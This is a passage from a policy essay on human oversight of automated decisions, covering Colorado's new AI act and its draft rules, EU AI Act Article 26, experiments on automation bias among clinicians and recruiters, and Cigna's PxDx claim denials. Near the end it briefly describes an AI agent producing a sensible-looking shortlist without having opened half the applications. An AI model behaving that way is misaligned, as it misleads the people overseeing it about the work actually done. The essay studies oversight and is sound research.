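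The lawsuit was not the only reason for the repeal. Legislators had been working to revise the act since 2024, and the new bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

xAI's suit could still affect the replacement law. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned in May that the suit might delay the law's start date, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the litigation was continuing in October. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027. It is unclear how much of xAI's case survives, since the suit challenged a law that the state has now replaced.

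No deployer ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 act, so it provides no evidence about continuous duties. The EU's postponement has also delayed such evidence.

### What the new act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It exempts anti-money-laundering technology, so a customer whose bank closes an account because of such software probably gains no rights under the act.

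If the retail chain used its ranking tool in Denver, it would have to tell applicants clearly that it was doing so, which it could do with a prominent link on its jobs page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. It would also have to keep records for three years. The rejected applicant could find out what personal data the chain had used, correct factual errors, and ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision, which the chain would have to provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

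The act defines meaningful human review in some detail. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- have training for the task;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors;
- not "default to the system output".

The last condition comes close to a legal ban on automation bias. It is also the hardest to verify, because a confirmed rejection looks the same whether the reviewer judged the case independently or deferred to the system.

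### Review on appeal and continuous oversight

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer's overseers to monitor the tool while it is in use, whether or not anyone complains. In Colorado, a reviewer looks at a decision only when the person it went against asks for a review. Colorado's act does not require the deployer to monitor the tool between these requests, or to suspend it if reviews reveal a fault.

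Reviewing appeals takes much less labour than checking every application. Suppose the chain rejects 45,000 of its 50,000 applicants and 2% of those rejected ask for a review. At half an hour each, the 900 reviews would take 450 hours, while spending five minutes on every application would take about 4,170 hours. The reviewer also starts with a claim that something specific went wrong. The woman with the gap in her work history can explain her illness and why it does not affect her ability to do the job. An overseer might take a long time to notice this unprompted.

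The weakness of appeals is that most people who suffer an error may never file one. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly ranked 50 people a year near the bottom after a long illness. If one in ten of them asks for a review and the reviewer decides every case correctly, only five get a fair decision. Those who appeal may also be the people with the most time, confidence and command of English, rather than those the tool treated worst. Continuous oversight could in principle catch all 50 errors, depending on how well overseers perform.

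Appeals also correct only false alarms, in which the tool rejects suitable people. Someone the tool wrongly approves has no reason to object, so a hospital whose software passed an unqualified nurse would not learn of the mistake through appeals. But the right to review gives harmless people a remedy that the older delegated duties mostly did not. Exporters who lost their banks and patients whose pharmacies had orders refused had no comparable right to a fresh decision.

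An overseer can also stop a rejection letter before it goes out, whereas a successful appeal may come after someone else has taken the job.

#### The draft rules on review

Weiser must adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect. The first draft, dated 11 August, appears in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). It required a reviewer who had not made the original decision and, whenever feasible, did not work under the person who had. It barred managers from steering or punishing the reviewer and prohibited the use of automated decision tools in the review. The deployer had to reply within 45 days with reasons specific to the affected person's evidence and, where possible, suspend the adverse decision in the meantime.

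The deployer also had to record who conducted the review, when, with what evidence, and why they reached their conclusion. These records would include details that the logs under Article 26 might not. If the timestamps showed 40 reviews in ten minutes, for example, an inspector could tell, without knowing anything about the tool, that the reviewer had not read the evidence.

Under the same draft, a deployer that refused a review as commercially unreasonable had to prove that the review was unreasonable. Relevant factors included the harm, the cost, the deployer's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. That presumption might not cover a rejected applicant for a shop job, so a chain that rejected thousands of applicants could try to argue that reviewing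 those decisions would cost too much.

One of the draft's examples shows how narrow a valid review could be. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is too low. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. That is sensible if the cut-off is sound and the score is correct, but the review doesn't test whether applying the rule made sense for this customer.

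Another provision treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had real authority, but neither a reversal nor an override rate shows that the reviewer was right.

### The dispute over influence

In Colorado, as in New York, a deployer can avoid the main duties if its tool does not influence the decision enough. Colorado's threshold is lower. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, but it does not have to outweigh every other factor.

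The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October. Under it, a tool's output was presumed to have influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had seen it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that a person had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the presumption treats correlation as causation and removes the incentive to have people check the output.

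Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If a tool judges 95 applicants in 100 correctly and a careful recruiter judges all 100 correctly without its help, they will agree 95 times. A recruiter who accepts all the tool's judgments will agree 100 times. An outsider cannot tell these recruiters apart from a single decision, but the employer may be able to, and the presumption requires it to produce the evidence. An employer in New York can avoid the law through how it describes its process, whereas one in Colorado would need records of what somebody did. Some employers would then do real reviews. Others would fabricate records of them, but an investigator could test those records.

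Technology companies wanted a higher threshold for applying the law from the start. Their trade association, CCIA (2026), pointed to California, whose rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If Colorado adopted that test, many deployers could escape the duty to offer human review by saying a human was already involved.

Consumer groups think the October draft is already too lenient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the draft a positive step but told the hearing on 26 October that many of its rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. At the same hearing, business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication of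 the final rules. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, a deployer normally gets 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave the Department of Law an extra $46,190 for the budget year in which the act starts, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, however, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many deployers failed to correct their violations in time.

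### Who pays for discrimination

If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, the act also divides fault between the provider and the deployer according to what each did wrong. A contract cannot require either of them to cover damages that result from the other's acts or omissions.

Suppose a Colorado court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the provider 70% at fault and the chain 30%. The provider's standard terms might require the chain to reimburse it for any such claim. Under the new act, that clause is void, and the provider must pay its own $70,000. This gives the provider a reason to fix the tool that it would lack if its customers paid for every error. Both companies can still buy insurance, and the ban covers only discrimination claims.

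The protection does not apply if the deployer used the tool in a way the provider had not intended, documented, advertised or agreed to, as long as the provider supplied the required documentation. That documentation must include instructions for monitoring and human review. As under the EU AI Act, a provider could demand checks that few customers will carry out, and then argue that a customer who skipped them had used the tool in an unintended way. If a court agreed, the provider could use its instructions to shift much of the blame to the customer, which it could no longer do through an indemnity clause.

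## What human reviewers do with AI recommendations

Article 26 of the EU AI Act and Colorado's right to human review both depend on a person noticing when software makes a mistake. Researchers have tested how often people notice, mostly by showing doctors and recruiters recommendations that include known errors.

Some studies of human reviewers measure whether decisions get better on average when a person works with an AI system, and others measure whether the person catches the system's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by 20 researchers, calls the second error detection. It uses "synergy" for a person and an AI system that together do better than either alone. A hospital can achieve synergy even while its doctors get worse at detecting the software's errors.

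### Knee scans read with and without AI

In a 2023 study at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals judged whether 200 knee scans showed a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the joint. Each clinician read every scan twice, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis, with a two-week break in between. Half of the clinicians used the AI system first.

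The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the software. The software was right about 91% of the time, so the combination beat both. The study's breakdown of outcomes also shows what happened when the software was wrong. Scaled to 1,000 readings, it looks like this:

| | Software right (909 readings) | Software wrong (91 readings) | All 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician correct, working alone | 802 | 70 | 872 |
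| Clinician correct, shown the software's answer | 903 | 61 | 964 |

The clinicians gained 101 correct readings from seeing the software's correct answers and lost nine from seeing its wrong ones. A hospital that wants fewer misdiagnoses should accept that trade-off. But on the scans that the software got wrong, the clinicians were right 77% of the time alone and only 67% of the time when they could see its answer, so as overseers they missed a third of its errors.

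The researchers attributed 132 of the 290 errors (45.5%) that clinicians made with AI help to automation bias. They counted every case in which a clinician had been right alone and then agreed with the software's wrong answer. This probably overstates the effect, because clinicians evidently also change their minds about difficult scans for reasons unrelated to the software. In about 64 other readings, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the software was wrong. Subtracting those leaves a net loss of about 68 correct readings, equal to just under a quarter of the errors.

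These clinicians had much of the preparation that Article 14 asks providers to make possible. The researchers told them how well the software had performed, showed them examples of its mistakes, and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. The screen showed that confidence with a colour code. The software still misled them most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

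The software had the most influence on the clinicians without training in sports medicine, who also gained the most from it. They improved from 79.0% to 95.5%, and their average reading time fell from 16 seconds to nine. A manager looking at those figures would see faster and better work and have no reason to suspect that anyone had stopped checking.

The study took place in a laboratory, where participants answered a single question about each scan. Clinicians with real patients might take more care, or they might be too busy to do so. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

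### Doctors who received wrong advice

Reviewers have done much worse in other experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

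| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right or absent from dispute | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column covers mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. Even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The knee clinicians probably did better because the researchers had warned them about the software's mistakes, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had deliberately built up the radiologists' trust. Rating a mammogram also takes finer judgement than deciding whether a ligament has torn, so a suggestion can shift the rating more easily.

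AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

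About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the second group's six cases had a planted error. If those physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they scored only about 62% on the three with errors. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it.

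Explanations have not helped much either. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Doctors can also err by rejecting good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources, and it also outscored those with access to it. Economists who tested professional radiologists likewise found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave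 the predictions too little weight. They concluded that a hospital would usually do better to assign each case to either the AI system or a radiologist than to have a radiologist work with AI help.

Both language-model trials used models that are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. However, an experiment with recruiters suggests that rarer mistakes are not necessarily easier to catch.

### Recruiters and lenders

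In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés for a software engineering job, with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, accepted its recommendations more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. A provider that improves its AI may therefore weaken its customers' oversight of it.

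Better software can reduce the errors that get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 rankings and recruiters catch half of them, so 50 get through. If an improved version makes 40 errors and the recruiters, now less attentive, catch only four, 36 get through. Applicants as a group are better off, although the recruiters now provide almost no safeguard.

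The largest experiment on the kind of oversight the EU AI Act requires comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

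A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

This warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. With either system, when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time.

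The generic system still affected who got chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. They showed no such preference with the fair system, and tended to favour men with the generic one. Participants' own biases also persisted with either system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. But this reluctance did not protect applicants, because people overrode the fair system about as readily as the discriminatory generic one.

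The payments weaken the experiment as a test of oversight. Participants earned money for picking high performers, not for preventing discrimination, and the generic system predicted performance more accurately on the researchers' data, so someone who recognised its bias still had a financial reason to follow its recommendations. But many real recruiters are in the same position. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

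EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The Commission's researchers thus doubt a safeguard that the Commission's law relies on.

People follow a biased system more closely when they have little reason to prefer one applicant to another. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. After a first round without AI, participants received simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices came to reflect its bias. A ranking tool could influence reviewers in the same way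 at the retail chain, where hundreds of applicants for a shop job may look equally suitable.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In all of these experiments, the reviewers at least looked at the cases. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off denials without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At that speed, one recruiter could approve the rankings of all 50,000 of the retail chain's applicants in 17 hours.

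The software, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), was rule-based and used no machine learning. Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and the software flagged claims that did not match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the insurer used the doctors' signatures to meet this requirement. Automation bias does not explain the doctors' behaviour, because they were not weighing the software's output against anything, so it could not sway them.

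That requirement had once protected patients, perhaps unintentionally, because a properly reviewed denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process and Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, and it went on to add the test.

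Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. His case shows that a second review within the same company may add little.

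Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. The doctor who developed the system said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

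The speed is strong evidence that nobody reviewed these claims individually, but it does not show how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported on a letter in which members of Congress said that about 80% of certain denials of advance approval for treatment were overturned, and suggested that PxDx might be leaving patients with bills their insurance should cover. The comparison is loose, since advance approvals are a different kind of decision and patients with good cases are more likely to challenge a denial.

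Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised, because they used PxDx themselves. The judge rejected a reading of the plans that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

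At that stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the order is not a finding that Cigna did what they say. He considered evidence on one point, and it showed, in Cigna's favour, that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six patients. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The ruling matters beyond insurance because it treats a signature as not enough when a contract or statute promises a person's judgement. A European court could similarly interpret Article 26's requirement that overseers have "competence, training and authority", although no court has yet had the opportunity.

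### Who takes the blame

The PxDx denial letters carried the name of a doctor who, according to the former employees, had never seen the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation.

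One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Public attention settled more on them than on the design that returned control to them just when the speed sensors had failed. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI oversight, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

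Journalists named individual Cigna doctors, but the patients sued the company. Article 26 also places its duties on the deployer, so the retail chain would be fined rather than its recruiter, though the chain might then dismiss the recruiter. Elish's idea that blame falls on the nearest human may apply better one level up, to the chain. It is the party nearest to the applicant, and it could end up paying for faults in a model that only the provider can inspect.

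After examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that the evidence mostly shows people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He said the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security, make flawed tools look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff when the tools fail. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool.

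The experiments support the first step of this argument only in part. Reviewers miss many errors, but the knee clinicians caught two-thirds of them, and every error would have gone uncaught without a reviewer. Whether oversight legitimises bad tools depends on what would happen without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool wrongly rejects 100 people and a reviewer rescues 30. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the reviewer has helped 30 people. If the agency would otherwise have kept an older process that wrongly rejected 50, the promise of human review has led to 70 wrongful rejections instead of 50.

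Cigna's case fits the second possibility fairly well. According to ProPublica, the company's lawyers approved the system, and in court the company defended it by pointing to its doctors' participation. Without doctors' signatures, Cigna probably could not have issued the denials in states that require a medical review. But one insurer's case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and measuring it would require finding out which tools organisations would have abandoned if they could not appoint a reviewer.

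### When reviewers catch more errors

The best evidence that oversight can work outside a laboratory comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

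These workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had independent information to compare with the score. Similarly, in the economists' experiment, giving radiologists more information about the patient improved their performance, while giving them AI predictions did not. A recruiter who sees only a name and a rank has no such information, and in the earlier example would need to read the woman's whole application to learn about her illness.

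Reviewers also seem to do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system, including one that had them decide before seeing its answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, participants liked them least, so staff who are allowed to choose their own software will probably not choose one of them.

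In the mammogram study, when the AI suggested a wrong rating, very experienced radiologists still gave the right one 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. This is awkward for deployers who hope AI will let them employ less experienced staff, because those staff gain the most from the software when it is right and catch the fewest of its errors.

The evidence on time is thin, since none of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others and compared their results. The Cigna case shows that 1.2 seconds is too little. But the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes a case and still followed wrong advice, so time alone is not enough. The effect of authority is equally uncertain. The staff in Allegheny County overrode bad scores even though they needed permission, but nobody measured how many more they would have overridden if they hadn't needed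 it.

Professionals, including those Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed, often ask for feedback, but experience with a system may not teach people when to distrust it. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A recruiter will probably learn even less, because no one finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

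A short test beforehand may reduce reviewers' bias a little. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. The effect could fade once the test becomes routine.

The knee researchers instead proposed withholding the AI's answer when it was likely to mislead. They identified a range of uncertain outputs, covering only 16 of the 200 scans, in which the software misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. If the software had given no answer for those scans, they estimated, clinicians would have been misled 77 times instead of 132, a drop of 41.7%. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6%, and helpful corrections by only 3.2%.

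Those figures come from a simulation that combined the clinicians' existing answers, and the researchers chose the range using the same scans they then tested it on, which tends to make results look better than they are. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since studied a second model that decides when to suppress the first one's predictions, and report in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* that this can improve joint performance. Suppressing predictions gives reviewers a reason to think for themselves on the cases where they are most needed. It cannot help with the wrong predictions that are let through, and in the knee study's simulation, clinicians would still have been misled in more than half of the cases where they originally were.

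## What separates real checking from refusal and paperwork

Here are the cases side by side. A "yes" means letting through a transfer, a customer, a worker, an order of pills or a computer program's output.

| Case | Error punished | What a yes earns | Reliability of the check | What inspectors test | Who bears a refusal or report, and can they appeal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks' reports, to 2004 | Misses | The time saved on a form | Weak | Whether the bank reported transactions that later looked suspicious | Customer, who isn't told | Defensive reporting |
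| Italian banks' reports, 2012–13 | Misses, after a chance to explain | The time saved on a form | Uncertain | Individual transactions | Customer | More useful reports |
| Banks' small or foreign accounts | Misses | Very little | Fair, but costly for the account's size | Controls and breaches | Customer, with few rights of appeal | Whole groups refused, partly for other reasons |
| US employers, from 1986 | Both, but mostly misses | A worker, often easy to replace | Weak, because of forgeries | Forms, plus some workplace raids | Applicant, who can complain but rarely knows why | Refusals and paperwork |
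| English landlords | Mainly misses | Rent that another tenant would also pay | Good for British passports, weaker for other papers | Copies of documents | Applicant, who rarely knows why | Some refusals, extent unknown |
| Drug distributors before 2022 | Misses, seldom | A sale, often a large one | Fair | Mostly the design of the system | Pharmacy, which could ask for a higher limit | Mostly paperwork |
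| Drug distributors after 2022 | Misses | The same sale | Crude, since it measures quantity | Detailed settlement rules | Pharmacy and its patients | More blocking, probably some of it excessive |
| New York City employers | Missing audits and notices | Cheaper hiring | Group averages only | Published audits | Applicant, with no appeal under this law | Few audits, many gaps |
| Cigna's doctors | Denials without a doctor's review | About $135 a claim in one estimate | Unknown, since they opened no files | Signatures | Patient, who can appeal | Paperwork |

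Article 26 of the EU AI Act and Colorado's new act are missing because neither has produced results yet.

The table can suggest causes but not prove them. Its nine rows are too few to separate the effects of this many features, several of which change together. Researchers and journalists also tend to study duties that have gone wrong.

How much a firm gains from letting something through seems to explain the most. Distributors and Cigna made money this way, and their procedures stopped very little. Banks with small accounts and landlords with a queue of applicants gained almost nothing from accepting someone, and some turned people away. Distributors after 2022 fit this pattern worst, because they still gain from sales but now cancel flagged orders automatically. The penalty for missing a bad order changed, so the gain from letting something through matters only in comparison with the penalty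 the firm expects.

Refusals also spread where checkers faced few consequences for a false alarm. American employers fit this pattern less neatly because the 1986 law also banned discrimination, but the authorities penalised it so rarely that employers risked little by discriminating.

The clearest improvement came in Italy, where inspectors examined individual transactions and the authorities then acted on the findings. American regulators also examined individual transactions, but banks sent them defensive reports. The difference may be partly because the Italian banks had a chance to explain themselves.

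The reliability of the check explains less than one might expect. McKesson's employees noticed the pharmacy in Kermit months before the company stopped supplying it. The table also doesn't support the idea that a right of appeal is enough to produce real scrutiny, since Cigna's patients had one.

### When courts accept procedures as proof

Paperwork protects a firm only if regulators and courts accept it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used American law against job discrimination to explain how they might come to accept it. The law was vague, so employers adopted visible procedures such as anti-discrimination policies, complaints offices and formal evaluations. Other employers copied them, and lawyers recommended them. Eventually judges began to treat the procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, whether or not they prevented discrimination. Edelman called this process legal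 endogeneity, because the organisations that a law governs end up shaping what it means. The procedures are a form of symbolic compliance, which is close to what earlier sections called paper compliance.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) found that judges relied on such procedures more and more over time, especially in cases that depended on the employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then studied whether this reliance was associated with victories for employers. Trained law students coded 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded "deference" whenever a judge treated a procedure as a sign of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

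District court judges deferred to employers' procedures in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. Each procedure a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43%, that would lower the chance to about 20%. A procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate was associated with only a slightly larger fall. In one case, the employer's harassment policy required the employee to complain to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

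The study cannot show that deference caused the employers' victories. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its procedures afterwards to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues answer that the link also held among opinions by the same judge, and in rulings on whether a case should go to trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. These findings make it less likely that judges deliberately used the procedures to justify decisions they had already made. But employers with formal procedures may have actually discriminated less, and the researchers could not rule this out because they had no independent measure of who had discriminated. The opinions are also more than 25 years old.

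Some procedures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers appointed more women and minority managers after agreeing to hiring goals and timetables for which the government held them accountable. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, lists as an open question the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective. These examples suggest one plausible answer, which is that a procedure needs a target that someone outside the firm can measure.

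Article 26 has the features that Edelman's account starts from. Its requirement of "necessary competence" is vague, official guidance is late, and nobody can observe whether a recruiter thought about a ranking. If most large employers adopt the same two-hour course for overseers, a court may come to define competence as having taken the course. This is not inevitable, since the judge in the Cigna ruling refused to accept a doctor's click as a medical decision.

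### Where AI differs from the older cases

Most deployers resemble the distributors before 2022. The retail chain saves a little money each time a recruiter accepts a ranking without reading it. If the duties took effect tomorrow, such a firm would probably comply only on paper unless inspectors looked beyond its files.

A deployer has more reason to give up or restrict a tool when it saves little and a mistake could be expensive. A small shop might give up its hiring tool, and a company with a customer chatbot might block every medical question, or every user it suspects of being under 18. Blocking users like this is similar to what banks did to remittance firms, because people lose a service over a risk that most of them do not pose.

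#### Evidence that deployers are holding back

Some survey evidence suggests that employers are restricting AI use to protect themselves legally. In a 2024 survey by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, 73% of executives said their organisations were reducing AI use in human resources because of regulatory uncertainty. Nearly 85% worried about lawsuits over such uses.

In 2026 employers were still worried, but many used the tools anyway. Littler's *Annual Employer Survey Report* (2026) covers more than 300 American executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals. In it, 79% were concerned about AI-related litigation over the next year, and 54% said their organisation used AI in human resources. The earlier survey found 66% using it, but covered only top executives, so use may not have fallen.

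The 2026 survey also found that 41% of employers limited AI for certain functions or decisions. Some presumably feared a lawsuit, and others may have doubted that the tool was good enough. The survey found that 54% restricted what information staff could enter, which protects trade secrets and personal data. A firm would want that protection even if no law required human oversight. Fear of lawsuits may also have motivated these restrictions, though, because privacy was the most common litigation worry, at 49%.

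Employers say that legal risk makes them cautious, but these figures do not show how many have banned a useful tool because of it. There is clearer evidence that paperwork has grown. The share of employers with a formal AI policy rose from 38% to 68% in a year, yet only a quarter gave staff training based on legal and ethical risks. A policy may still lead to better practice later.

#### Who loses when a firm refuses software

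A bank that closes an account harms its customer directly, while a ban on the ranking tool only sends applicants back to a human reader. Refusing software can still do serious harm. At the accuracy rates in the Beijing knee study, a hospital that banned the software for fear of liability would have about 92 more wrong readings per 1,000. Its patients would not know the ban had affected them, so they would be even less likely to complain than the exporters who lost their banks.

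AI is easier to police than crime in some respects. A hiring tool does not change its behaviour to get past the recruiter, as money launderers do when banks improve their checks. It also tends to repeat its mistakes, so a fault found in one test probably affects many applicants. The provider can correct that fault for every customer at once, and banks have no equivalent way to stop launderers.

These advantages shrink with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. A recruiter might approve a sensible-looking shortlist without knowing that the agent had failed to open half the applications.

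### Penalties for both kinds of error

Among these cases, the 1986 immigration law is the best test of penalising unjustified refusals. The results were poor, partly because enforcement relied on complaints. GAO's paired testers found the kind of unjustified refusal that complaints missed, so a regulator that wants to punish such refusals would need testers too.

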